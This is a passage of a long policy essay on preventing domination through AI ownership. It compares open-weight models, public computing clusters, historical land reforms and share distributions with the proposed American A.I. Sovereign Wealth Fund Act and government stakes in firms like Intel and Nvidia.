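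OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is evidence that companies could build agents differently. Its central software runs on the user's own device and manages the agent's connections. Users can replace the underlying model with a one-line command, according to *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026). Von Thun already accepts that models are easy to swap, so this isn't a refutation, but it does suggest that lock-in comes from where a company chooses to keep the user's data and connections. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* raises the possibility that AI will become good enough at converting workflows between systems to make switching easy.

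Competition is also strong for now, as von Thun concedes and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) emphasises. In *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, finds that starting an agent business is easier than training a model, but that new firms struggle to grow because they need users, data and connections to other services. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, which concerns the European Union's Digital Markets Act, treats established platforms shutting out independent agents as a more immediate risk than agents becoming gatekeepers.

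Even with many competitors, each company has some power over its own users if leaving is expensive. If moving to another agent would cost someone $800 in time and lost work, the company can worsen its terms by almost $800 before that person gains by leaving. Von Thun recommends rules that let users take their data and connections with them, which would lower that figure. Moure and colleagues favour open protocols, which are shared technical standards that let different AI applications reach the same data. Both are control remedies, because they limit what a company can do to people who already have access.

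### Possession of an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Once people have downloaded it, the developer cannot retire it, raise its price or cut them off. The developer also cannot take it back from someone who misuses it. If residents had copies of the model behind the generous controller's payroll system, a threat to switch the system off would be much weaker. They would still need the payroll records, a bank that accepts the instructions and somewhere to run the model.

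The hardware can be a serious obstacle. Some open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. Holding that much in memory takes sixteen high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes apiece. Few households have that many, but a hospital, a city or a group of small firms could afford them, and others can rent the hardware. Any data centre may be able to host the same open-weight model, so a customer who has a dispute with one host can move to another and keep the model. Customers lose this option if the controller also owns the data centres or decides who may buy chips.

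Possessing a model does less to counter relative decline. A free copy saves its holder the price of a subscription and may help a small business compete. But if most income eventually goes to the owners of computers and robots, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a copy of a model that everyone else also has would earn its holder almost nothing.

Open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on average, though it may be longer on particular tasks. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) warn in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open AI may fail to spread power if frontier models keep or extend their lead, or if people need capital to benefit from open models.

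How much the lag matters depends on the task. A payroll system only needs to be good enough, so last year's model may serve for years. In a lawsuit, a cyberattack or an election campaign, each side is trying to beat the other, and a small disadvantage can decide the result. So an old copy may keep essential services running but do little to help residents in a conflict with a controller using newer systems.

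If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the three-month lag would also grow, reaching fifteen months after a year. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* notes that today's large internet platforms championed openness while growing, then closed their systems once dominant. An AI company could do the same. People would keep the copies they had, but someone else would have to train the successors.

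### Public computing clusters and public or cooperative developers

A public computing cluster would lower the cost of training those successors. California's bill SB 1047 included one called CalCompute, for startups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor, who vetoed it in 2024. Salvaggio finds OpenAI's opposition hard to reconcile with its later support for broad access, though he allows that the company may have objected to state-level regulation or to the bill's details. In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which set up a consortium to plan the cluster.

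Users of such a cluster only have permission to use its chips, and the state could turn them away or cut the budget. But they can keep any model they train there, so temporary permission can produce a lasting possession. As a remedy for relative decline, the cluster directly benefits startups and researchers, while households gain only if new competitors lower prices or create jobs. Whether the cluster reduces domination depends on its size, because one suited to academic projects would not produce a rival to the generous controller's systems.

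Governments and cooperatives can also train models themselves. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained the open-weight model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released another, Apertus, in 2025. Neither matched the leading commercial models of its year. BigScience was also a one-year project. A lasting alternative would need money for a new model every year or so.

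A well-funded public developer would give residents an AI supplier that the generous controller does not run. It would also give whoever directs it a great deal of power, which is the problem Knoll found in Walzer's reliance on the state. A cooperative could give each member a vote, but it would have to raise money for chips without selling control to investors. Several separate developers would be safer than one, since residents could turn to another if officials misused the first.

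People without chips still have data that developers want. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form groups to bargain over its use in AI. The groups could ask for payment (a sharing remedy) and for limits on what developers do with the resulting models (a control remedy). They have bargaining power because developers need new data to train the next model. They have less power over existing systems, and they lose their bargaining power if enough members make separate deals.

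### Whether wide access creates countervailing power

Some people expect access to AI to shift power even if users only have permission to use the models and don't possess them. Large organisations have long benefited from having more time and expertise than the people they deal with. An AI agent could read a contract for one of those people, notice an overcharge and pursue a refund at almost no cost.

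A company that overcharged a million customers by $50 each would keep $49.5 million if one in a hundred complained and got a refund. If AI agents obtained refunds for half the customers, it would keep $25 million, and overcharging would become less attractive. The same agents could help residents examine a council's spending or appeal against an official decision. The Straits Times presents the larger contest as being over who keeps the savings from AI, since companies will also use agents, in part to replace workers.

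The customers get refunds only because a court, a regulator or the prospect of losing business can make the company pay. An agent makes these checks easier to use but cannot replace them.

The agent also has to act in the user's interests. According to von Thun, users currently cannot know whether an agent is doing so or serving the company that owns it. This matters most when the user's complaint is against that company. An agent that runs an open-weight model on the user's own device would reduce this risk, and its supplier could not withdraw it during a dispute.

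Even a loyal agent needs other organisations to deal with it. The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse and that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America have moved to stop outside agents logging in to customers' accounts. The banks may have good security reasons for this, but an agent without access to an account cannot move the customer's money. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, names limited gatekeeping, low switching costs and no exclusionary behaviour as conditions for users to benefit from AI markets in the long run.

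Universal access to AI helps a user only if the other side's AI is not so much better or more numerous that it cancels out the user's gain. A single free AI agent may do well against a company's call centre but badly against ten thousand copies of a newer model defending the company.

In a country with working courts and several AI suppliers, these conditions could hold well enough for wide access to reduce domination by ordinary companies. The conditions are unlikely to hold against the generous controller, who supplies the agents and runs the services those agents would have to deal with. A resident could ask one of the controller's agents to draft a complaint about a missed payment, but no court could make the controller pay.

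## Redistributing control through land reform and broad ownership

A landlord whose tenants have nowhere else to farm has much the same power as an AI controller who can close accounts and stop payments. In Taiwan in the late 1940s, landlords rarely put leases in writing, and tenants could easily lose their land. Rents averaged 57 per cent of the harvest in a 1948 survey (Kim and Wang 2024, *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*). In Japan, about 70 per cent of farmers rented some or all of their land, for 50 to 70 per cent of the crop (Williamson 1951, *Land Reform in Japan*).

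Extra income would not have freed these tenants. Suppose a tenant harvests 100 sacks of rice and pays 50 in rent. If the government gives him another 10 sacks and he has no other land to move to, the landlord can raise the rent to 60. Transferring the field gives the tenant the whole harvest and ends the landlord's power to evict him.

Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They would rather spread income-producing assets and skills before inequality grows ("predistribution") than tax the winners afterwards. They argue that by the time people need payments funded by those taxes, the owners of AI may be too powerful to tax.

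### Japan's land reform, 1946 to 1950

General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the Allied occupation of Japan, ordered the government to reform farm ownership in December 1945, and parliament passed the main law in October 1946. Landlords who lived outside the village where they owned farmland had to sell all of it. Those who lived in the village could keep, on average, about one hectare of rented-out land, or four on the northern island of Hokkaido. Owners could keep more land if they farmed it themselves, up to about three hectares in most of the country.

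More than 11,000 elected village commissions carried out the law. Each began with five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned most of the land they worked, so landlords were a minority on the commissions that decided which of their fields to sell.

The government bought the land with 24-year bonds and resold it to the sitting tenants, who could pay over 24 years. It set the price of rice paddy at 40 times a fixed official rent, an average of 760 yen for a tenth of a hectare. At the rice price of autumn 1945, that was worth about two and a half harvests. Inflation then destroyed the value of the bonds. Ouchi calculates in *The Japanese Land Reform* that by 1950 the price set for an average paddy was worth about 5 per cent of one year's crop, and concludes that the landlords had in effect lost their property without compensation.

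Each field passed from landlord to government and then from government to tenant, so 30 million parcels required some 60 million entries in the land registers. Officials had almost finished by March 1950. Few farmers moved house. According to Williamson, tenanted land fell from 46 to 11 per cent of the cultivated area.

The new owners had limited rights. They needed official approval to mortgage the land while they were still paying for it, and anyone who stopped farming had to sell it back to the government. In 1952 a further law restricted farmland sales to preserve the new pattern of ownership. *Tillers of Prosperity* (Kitamura, 2022) describes this law as completing the reform.

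The landlords lost their livelihood and their place at the top of village society at the same time. Ouchi adds that many used their education to get posts in village offices and farm cooperatives, so they kept some local influence. Landlords also sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1956.

### Taiwan's land reform, 1949 to 1953

Taiwan's ruling Nationalist Party, the Kuomintang (KMT), had just lost mainland China to a Communist movement that promised peasants land. The KMT began its own land reform in 1949 by capping rents at 37.5 per cent of the yield and requiring written leases of at least six years. From 1951 it sold tenants public land, most of it confiscated from Japanese owners. In 1953 it required private landlords to give up holdings above roughly three hectares of average paddy or six of dry land.

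This last phase moved about 139,000 hectares to 194,823 households. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) reports that tenants paid about 32 per cent of the market value and that the share of land farmed by tenants fell from 41 to 10 per cent. The share of households that were tenants fell less, from 36.3 to 21.5 per cent over the three phases, according to Kim and Wang. Recipients could not sell for ten years unless they paid for the land early, and the government made regular follow-up checks.

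The reform also took land from people who had not dominated a village. According to Kim and Wang, about 87,000 joint owners gave up nearly 100,000 hectares in the third phase, an average of just over one hectare each.

The landlords received bonds and shares in state-owned industrial companies. Kim and Wang report that local elites soon acquired the shares, and they cite research showing that members of the pre-war elite, not the compensated landlords, dominated the companies' boards after 1954. The reform therefore let tenants decide what to plant in the fields they received, but seldom gave landlords a say in running the companies whose shares they received.

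### Who gained the power that landlords lost

In Japan and Taiwan, the authorities that forced landlords to sell were stronger than the landlords and had few ties to them. Chiang and colleagues contrast this with India, the Philippines and South Vietnam, where landlords had close ties to politicians, and governments only partly carried out their reforms. Huang and Manning are right that late redistribution usually meets powerful resistance. An occupying army overcame it in Japan, and an exiled regime ruling under martial law overcame it in Taiwan. Most people would not want to rely on either to reform AI ownership.

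A ruler strong enough to dispossess landlords may also be doing it for his own benefit. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) models an autocrat who uses land reform to increase his own power. It cites Michael Albertus, who found that land reform was more common under dictatorship than under democracy in Latin America, where governments redistributed some 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008. In *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution Under Autocracy*, Albertus studies 15,000 expropriations under Peru's military government and argues that rulers can take land to destroy rival elites and to win the support of groups that might otherwise resist.

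The timing of expropriation in Mexico also fits this explanation. Garfias's *Elite Competition and State Capacity Development* finds that expropriation rose because the Great Depression weakened the old economic elite relative to the new rulers.

Chiang and colleagues studied how the East Asian reforms affected voting. Across 6,408 Japanese localities, they compared the share of households that received land with results in the 1955 election, controlling for how each place had voted before the reform. Where the share of recipients was one standard deviation higher (about 25 percentage points), the right-wing parties did 1.5 points better and the Socialists 1.5 points worse. Chiang and colleagues think the new landowners wanted political stability. Gratitude for the land is an unlikely explanation, because the Socialists had backed the reform and led the government when the transfers began.

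A study of Taiwan's land reform concludes that it helped keep the KMT in power, but the study's estimates support this less firmly. In an average township, 18 per cent of households received land and almost 10 per cent lost some. Multiplying these shares by the estimated effects gives the KMT a gain of about 9 percentage points from the recipients and a loss of about 7 from those who lost land. The difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The election data also begin only in 1972, nearly twenty years after the reform. A survey result counts more strongly against the idea that property makes people politically independent. Residents of places with more recipients were more likely to agree that opposition parties make politics chaotic.

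### Mexico's land without full title

Mexico redistributed far more land but gave recipients much less control. The reform, which began during the revolution and expanded in the 1930s, eventually covered 103 million hectares, over half the country. About 3.5 million families received land through some 32,000 *ejidos*, communities whose members could use their plots but did not own them outright.

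de Janvry, Gonzalez-Navarro and Sadoulet (2011), in *Can a Populist Political Party Bear the Risk of Granting Complete Property Rights?*, describe how this tied farmers to the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed for most of the century. Members could not sell their land or hire labour, and they could not leave a plot idle for two years to work elsewhere. Since they could not mortgage it, they borrowed from a state bank. State companies sold them supplies and bought their crops, and the ejido's political bosses were expected to deliver its votes to the PRI as a block. A farmer no longer feared the old landlord, but a local boss could now threaten his credit, his water and perhaps his plot.

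Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues (2016), in *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, looked for this political motive in data on Mexican states from 1917 to 1992. Governments distributed more land in election years and where rural unrest was a greater threat. Support for the PRI eroded more slowly in states that received more land, but those states had lower long-term growth as a result. *Political constraints and state capacity* finds that in areas where the PRI expected more political opposition, it placed new land grants farther from municipal centres, where public services are harder to provide.

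In 1992 Mexico changed its constitution and began issuing certificates that let community members rent out their plots, sell them within the community and farm them as they liked. Most already had the land, so the programme mainly changed their rights over it. Because certification took until 2006 to cover the country, researchers could compare how the same communities voted before and after they were certified.

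The results conflict. *Are Land Reforms Granting Complete Property Rights Politically Risky?*, which covers six federal elections, finds a shift towards the main pro-market party equal to 6.8 per cent of its average vote share, or about two percentage points for a party that averages 30 per cent of the vote. But *Mexico's land certification program* finds no loss of votes for the party in power and no move to the right. The rules that made farmers dependent are well documented, but it is less certain that removing them changed how people voted.

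### Russia's vouchers, 1992 to 1994

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange their vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into an investment fund or sell them. About 148 million people were eligible and nearly all took part, making this one of the widest distributions of productive assets ever attempted.

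Most companies chose a version of the scheme that let their managers and workers together buy 51 per cent of the voting shares at a low price. Workers then formally owned a large part of Russian industry, but their managers ran it. Workers depended on those managers for their wages and often for housing, and many managers pressed them not to sell to outsiders, or bought the shares themselves. Some companies kept their own share registers and struck out the names of unwelcome investors.

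Citizens who worked elsewhere fared no better. Inflation was reducing what the voucher's face value could buy, few people could tell which companies were worth owning, and many sold their vouchers for the equivalent of $4 to $20. Hundreds of voucher funds collected the rest, and some of these funds disappeared with the assets.

The best-known concentration of ownership in Russian industry came slightly later, through a separate programme. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged large stakes in oil and metals companies as security. When it did not repay, the banks auctioned the stakes, mostly to firms connected with themselves. The vouchers did not cause those sales, but they had left millions of small shareholders with no organisation through which to resist.

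A Taiwanese farmer with half a hectare could grow rice on it without anyone's cooperation. A Russian steelworker's few shares could give him control only through votes, which he had little chance of using against his own employer.

### Property-owning democracy and capital endowments

In 1964, the British economist James Meade considered what would happen if automation greatly reduced the need for labour. He feared a society in which a few very rich people owned the machines and most others competed for poorly paid work. A welfare state could tax the owners and support everyone else, but the same few people would still own the machines. Meade preferred what he called a property-owning democracy, in which progressive taxes on gifts and inheritances, among other measures, would spread wealth across the population. He also wanted the state to own part of the country's capital and pay out the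 returns.

The American philosopher John Rawls took up the idea. As Huang and Manning summarise his objection, welfare-state capitalism can guarantee a minimum income while a small group keeps most of the wealth and, with it, outsized influence on politics. Rawls wanted to spread productive assets and education before people enter the market, so that they could manage their own affairs.

Huang and Manning say Rawls ranked this system above every form of socialism he analysed. His last book on the subject, *Justice as Fairness* (2001), is more cautious, holding that a liberal socialism with publicly owned capital and firms that may be run by their workers could also satisfy his principles. The choice between the two systems affects control because a worker-run firm gives people votes over how to use an asset, whereas a diversified portfolio mainly gives them returns.

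Universal capital endowments would give everyone a lump sum or a stake. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed £15 for each person on turning 21. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed $80,000 in 1999. Someone who spends $40,000 a year could live on that for two years, which is long enough to leave a bad employer and look for another. Capital can therefore reduce domination by any one employer without giving its holder a vote. It does much less against a controller who runs every business, because there is no other employer to go to.

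Restrictions on how people invest an endowment can remove the little control it gives them. A 2025 American law provides $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 and requires the money to go into funds that track the stock market. Each child owns a tiny part of hundreds of companies, but the fund's manager normally casts the shareholder votes.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish trade unions tried to acquire the votes as well. Rudolf Meidner, an economist at their main confederation, proposed in the mid-1970s that larger companies issue new shares each year worth 20 per cent of their profits. The shares would go to funds run by the unions and would never be sold.

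If a company's yearly profit is 10 per cent of its share value, the new shares come to 2 per cent of that value. The original owners' stake is then divided by 1.02 each year and drops below half after about 35 years. At a profit rate of 20 per cent, this takes about 18 years. The companies would keep all their cash, and control would move gradually and predictably.

Because the transfer was slow and visible, its opponents had decades to stop it. Business owners organised large demonstrations, and the Social Democratic government passed a much weaker law in 1983. The law created five regional funds that bought shares on the market with money from a profits tax and a payroll levy. Each fund could hold at most 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, so the five together could not form a majority. A centre-right government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election.

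Opponents also objected on principle. Individual workers would have received no shares under Meidner's plan, so control of most large companies would have passed to union officials. Union members could have voted those officials out, a power tenants did not have over landlords, but Swedes outside the unions could not.

### Dividing farmland and dividing an AI company

Reformers can divide an estate because each part still works as a farm. However, Kim and Wang find that breaking up Taiwan's private estates did not raise rice yields, possibly because it left some farms too small to be viable. *The Fable of Land Reform* argues that Japan's reform removed a source of credit for farmers, because local elites had financed them through leases, and that it slowed productivity growth. Kitamura's evidence suggests otherwise, since areas with more owner-farmers adopted more machinery once cheap models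 arrived. In both accounts, the farms kept producing food under their new owners.

A frontier AI developer would produce nothing if its assets were physically divided among a million households. Training a leading model takes specialised staff and tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a household could do nothing with a millionth of the model's parameters.

The chips that run finished models are easier to divide. A cluster of 100,000 modern data-centre chips, with eight to a server, can be split into 12,500 servers, each able to hold a complete copy of a trillion-parameter model. Land can't be copied this way, so giving a field to one family means another goes without it. But if the servers stayed in the controller's building and ran on his electricity supply, their owners would still depend on him, much as ejido farmers had land but depended on the state for everything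 else.

If an enterprise must stay whole, reformers can divide only its shares, which may transfer little control. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means judged that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder had a large enough stake to challenge them. The largest of the telephone company AT&T's several hundred thousand shareholders owned less than 1 per cent of it.

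A large owner can keep control even after a reform distributes most of a company's shares to the public. Suppose a founder keeps 20 per cent of an AI company and the other 80 per cent is spread across the whole population. If the holders of only a fifth of the public's shares vote, they cast 16 per cent of the possible votes, so the founder can outvote them even if they all oppose him.

Special share classes let a founder control a company while owning a small fraction of its stock. If his shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, he needs only about 9.1 per cent of the stock for a majority when every share is voted. Mark Zuckerberg has kept a majority of the votes at Meta in this way with roughly an eighth of its shares. A government could give the other seven-eighths to the public without changing who appoints the board.

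Huang and Manning expect broad ownership to produce more varied decisions about technology, but several of the instruments they suggest would not do so by themselves. Citizens who bought an "AI bond" would receive interest and a dividend but no vote. Employee share plans often hold the shares in a trust, and at private American companies the trustee votes them on most questions. Their example of Mondragon, a federation of Spanish cooperatives, comes closer, because its worker-members elect the people who run their cooperatives.

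### When broad ownership transfers control

A new owner's control depends first on being able to use the asset without the old owner's permission. Japanese tenants who received land through the reform could do this because they lived beside the fields and already knew how to farm them. People who own a server with a copy of a model could also do this if they can choose where to plug the server in and whom to hire to maintain it.

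Shareholders need a way to act together. At a frontier developer, this would require one vote per share with no special classes, and a representative body with the staff to study the company and the power to dismiss its chief executive. That body would also have to answer to the shareholders. Otherwise its officials would take over the founder's power, as Meidner's critics feared would happen with the unions. The same problem arises when a state holds the shares on everyone's behalf.

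Whether to allow resale is harder to decide. Russians could sell at once, and many did so before they understood what they owned. A ban on sales would keep ownership broad, as Growiec and colleagues recommend for universal basic capital, but somebody has to enforce it. Japan at first left much of the enforcement to village commissions that farmers elected. In Mexico the ruling party controlled enforcement, and the restrictions gave it another way to control the people they were supposed to protect. A fixed period without sales, like Taiwan's ten years, gives officials less discretion than a permanent system of permits.

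Owners need records that the former controller cannot alter. Japanese tenants' titles were entered in a public register that the landlords did not run, but some Russian shareholders relied on a list kept in their own manager's office. In a country where one person directs the AI systems behind every public service, the share register would also be on systems he controls, unless the reformers had first moved it elsewhere.

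## Government shareholdings and who casts the votes

When a government holds shares in AI companies on its citizens' behalf, an official casts the votes. This reduces domination only if a court or an electorate can restrain that official. Otherwise, the founder's power moves to a government that also has police and tax inspectors.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. Under the bill, large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in new shares, which would go into a public wealth fund run by a commission. The provisions are grouped below by whether they concern income or control.

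| Provision | Income or control |
|---|---|
| Tax of 50 per cent, paid in new shares | Both, because the shares carry dividends and votes |
| Threshold of $200 million in yearly AI sales | Neither; it determines which companies pay |
| Seven-member commission | Control, because its members decide how to vote the shares |
| Board seats for the commission's nominees | Control |
| Yearly payout of 5 per cent of the fund's value | Income, if Congress approves the spending |
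| Separation of AI from other businesses | Control over what a company may own; it also confines the public's stake to the AI part |

The threshold covers sales of AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It counts sales rather than profits, so it would also apply to a loss-making developer. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that the threshold covers a huge number of companies. A robot maker with $250 million in sales would hand over half its votes even if its customers could easily buy elsewhere.

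The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50 per cent of all a company's shares immediately after the company pays the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares must therefore issue 100 more, which gives the public half of the 200. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank that opposes the bill, reads it the same way in *An End to AI Competition?*. A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is worded loosely enough to be read as requiring only 50 new shares, which would give the public a third of the 150. Later share issues trigger the tax again, so a company that wanted to pay an engineer 100 shares would have to issue 200.

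### Votes and board seats under the bill

The new shares must match the company's existing classes, so a founder who holds special shares with extra votes would still lose voting power. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30 per cent.

Half the shares could give the commission a majority of the votes cast, because private shareholders rarely all vote. If the holders of four-fifths of the private shares vote, the commission casts 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56 per cent. At most American companies, whoever casts the most votes can fill every seat on the board, so the commission could choose all the directors. The bill requires it to elect as many as its shares allow.

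Those directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Nearly any decision serves at least one of these goals, so the commission would have wide discretion.

The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members may belong to one party. Commissioners may not own shares in the companies or have worked for them in the previous two years, and they may not take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission. The commission must publish its votes every quarter. Few founders accept checks like these, but citizens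 could not instruct or dismiss a commissioner themselves.

The bill would also protect commissioners by letting the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of commissions that wield executive power. On the day of the FTC ruling, the court also upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history.

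No court has considered whether casting shareholder votes counts as executive power. But a new body inside the Treasury that collects shares through a tax and uses them to change how companies behave looks more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve. If the ruling applies, the president could dismiss any commissioner who opposed him. The bill sets no quorum, so the remaining commissioners could keep voting even if the empty seats were never filled.

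The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the tools Congress still has. If the commission needed five votes to act, a party with the maximum of four members would need the vote of at least one commissioner from outside the party. This would make it harder for a president to direct companies through the commission, but also harder for the commission to stop a reckless founder.

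### Where the 5 per cent would come from

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates the fund's value at current share prices and promises everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per resident. The payment is yearly, although Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), gives it as monthly.

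The bill does not guarantee the payment. Congress would have to approve the spending, and it could choose health care or housing instead of cash. The fund would also need money coming in, and the tax lawyer Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies don't typically pay dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion on half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in all.

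Otherwise the fund would have to sell shares, which the bill permits but doesn't require. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake would shrink from 50 to about 30 per cent within ten years. The LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning legal scholarship, argues that the fund is large enough to sell shares regularly without weakening its influence. That may be true for a while, since a 30 per cent stake is often enough to be a company's largest shareholder, but each sale reduces the public's control of the company in order to provide the public with income.

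### Objections to the bill, and its prospects

The separation rule would limit companies' power less than its name suggests. Within 90 days, the FTC would have to make each AI company give up its other businesses, so Google's AI work could not share an owner with an unrelated business. But the bill counts chips, data centres and models all as AI businesses. One company could still own all three, and smaller developers could still depend on a cloud provider that competes with them.

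The American Action Forum worries most about the government's presence in every boardroom. It expects companies to use government directors to obtain contracts and keep out new competitors, and it expects the other directors to defer to them for fear of retaliation. It also objects that one body would own half of each competitor. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals' conduct, but the commission's directors would all pursue the same five goals, and the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

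Common ownership matters for domination as well as for prices. If the commission controlled the boards of competing developers, a president who controlled the commission could make all of those developers refuse the same customer.

Avi-Yonah thinks the government should have more control, because he considers AI a national security risk and sees regulation as the main benefit of public ownership. He recommends a "golden share", a single share that carries special powers over the company. He warns that if the government part-owns AI companies, voters may blame it for any harm those companies do. That would give officials a reason to prevent or hide the harm.

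The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, but it doesn't give the grounds. One likely argument is that the bill takes private property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. The government would answer that the transfer is a tax.

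The bill has not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no further action. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

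That improves the bill's chances, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, and the new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders plans to reintroduce a different bill in January, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but she mentions no such plan for the fund. Sanders is also due to chair the health, education and labour committee rather than Finance.

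President Trump has said he wants government stakes in AI companies too. According to Fortune (2026), the White House had not explained by June how large the stakes would be or how it would use them.

### Federal stakes in 41 companies

The Trump administration has already built a portfolio of stakes in companies without asking Congress. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 companies in which the government has acquired or sought a stake. Fifteen of those deals have closed, four have partly closed, and 22 have only been announced. The CBS News headline *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* therefore overstates the government's holdings.

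The chipmaker Intel is the largest case. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump said that days later he suggested Intel give the government 10 per cent, and that Tan agreed. The government committed up to $8.9 billion for the stake. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and a promise by the government to vote with the board on most matters. On paper, the government acquired income rights and little control, but it had already shown that it could threaten the chief executive's job.

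The income has not clearly reached the public either. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the stake had risen to $42 billion and that the gain did not appear in any budget document, because federal accounts treat a share purchase as money spent. The gain comes to almost $100 per resident, but no law entitles residents to any of it.

The government's golden share in U.S. Steel brings in no meaningful income but lets it veto decisions such as closing plants or moving production abroad. The government received the share in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The company's charter gives the vetoes to Trump personally, or someone he designates, for as long as he is president. In September 2025, according to press reports, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary invoked the veto. Workers there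 kept their jobs for the time being because an official chose to intervene, and no rule obliged him to do the same for another plant.

Holdings like these also affect competitors. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, whom Cato cites, asks who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a rival offered a better price. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let a Pentagon office keep buying stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037.

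### The president and Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 Trump intervened at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, although the government owned no stake in it. Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, resigned that month after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was a spy. On 17 November the chairman said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but five days later it voted unanimously to bring him back, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

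CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes the weekend in between. Trump and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang, the directors and their lawyers. Officials told the board that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not consider his return a problem. The directors also wanted to know what Trump would say in public. The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do."

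Trump may have exaggerated his part. CBS News also reports that the board had privately signalled interest in Huang's return before the weekend, and Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value since he left. The directors could have reached the same decision for their shareholders' sake. But ignoring the president would have been risky, because the government decides which chips Nvidia may export and was investigating one of its major customers.

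On the day Nvidia announced the decision, Trump told CNBC he would have "loved" to take a stake in the company but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. Semafor then reported that he was considering a stake. His own Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026). The White House says that outside institutions manage his portfolio and that he has no say in it.

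A ban on government voting would have changed nothing at Nvidia, because the government had no votes to cast. The Sanders bill would cover Nvidia, because it sells computing equipment for AI. If the bill's commission held half the votes, a president who could dismiss commissioners could have Nvidia's directors replaced instead of having to persuade them. The commission would at least have to publish its vote. In a statement quoted by Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, Nvidia acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government" but did not name the officials or disclose what they said. Democrats have promised to investigate, and a congressional inquiry could expose such pressure, though only after the board has acted.

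### Non-voting shares, independent trustees and Norway's fund

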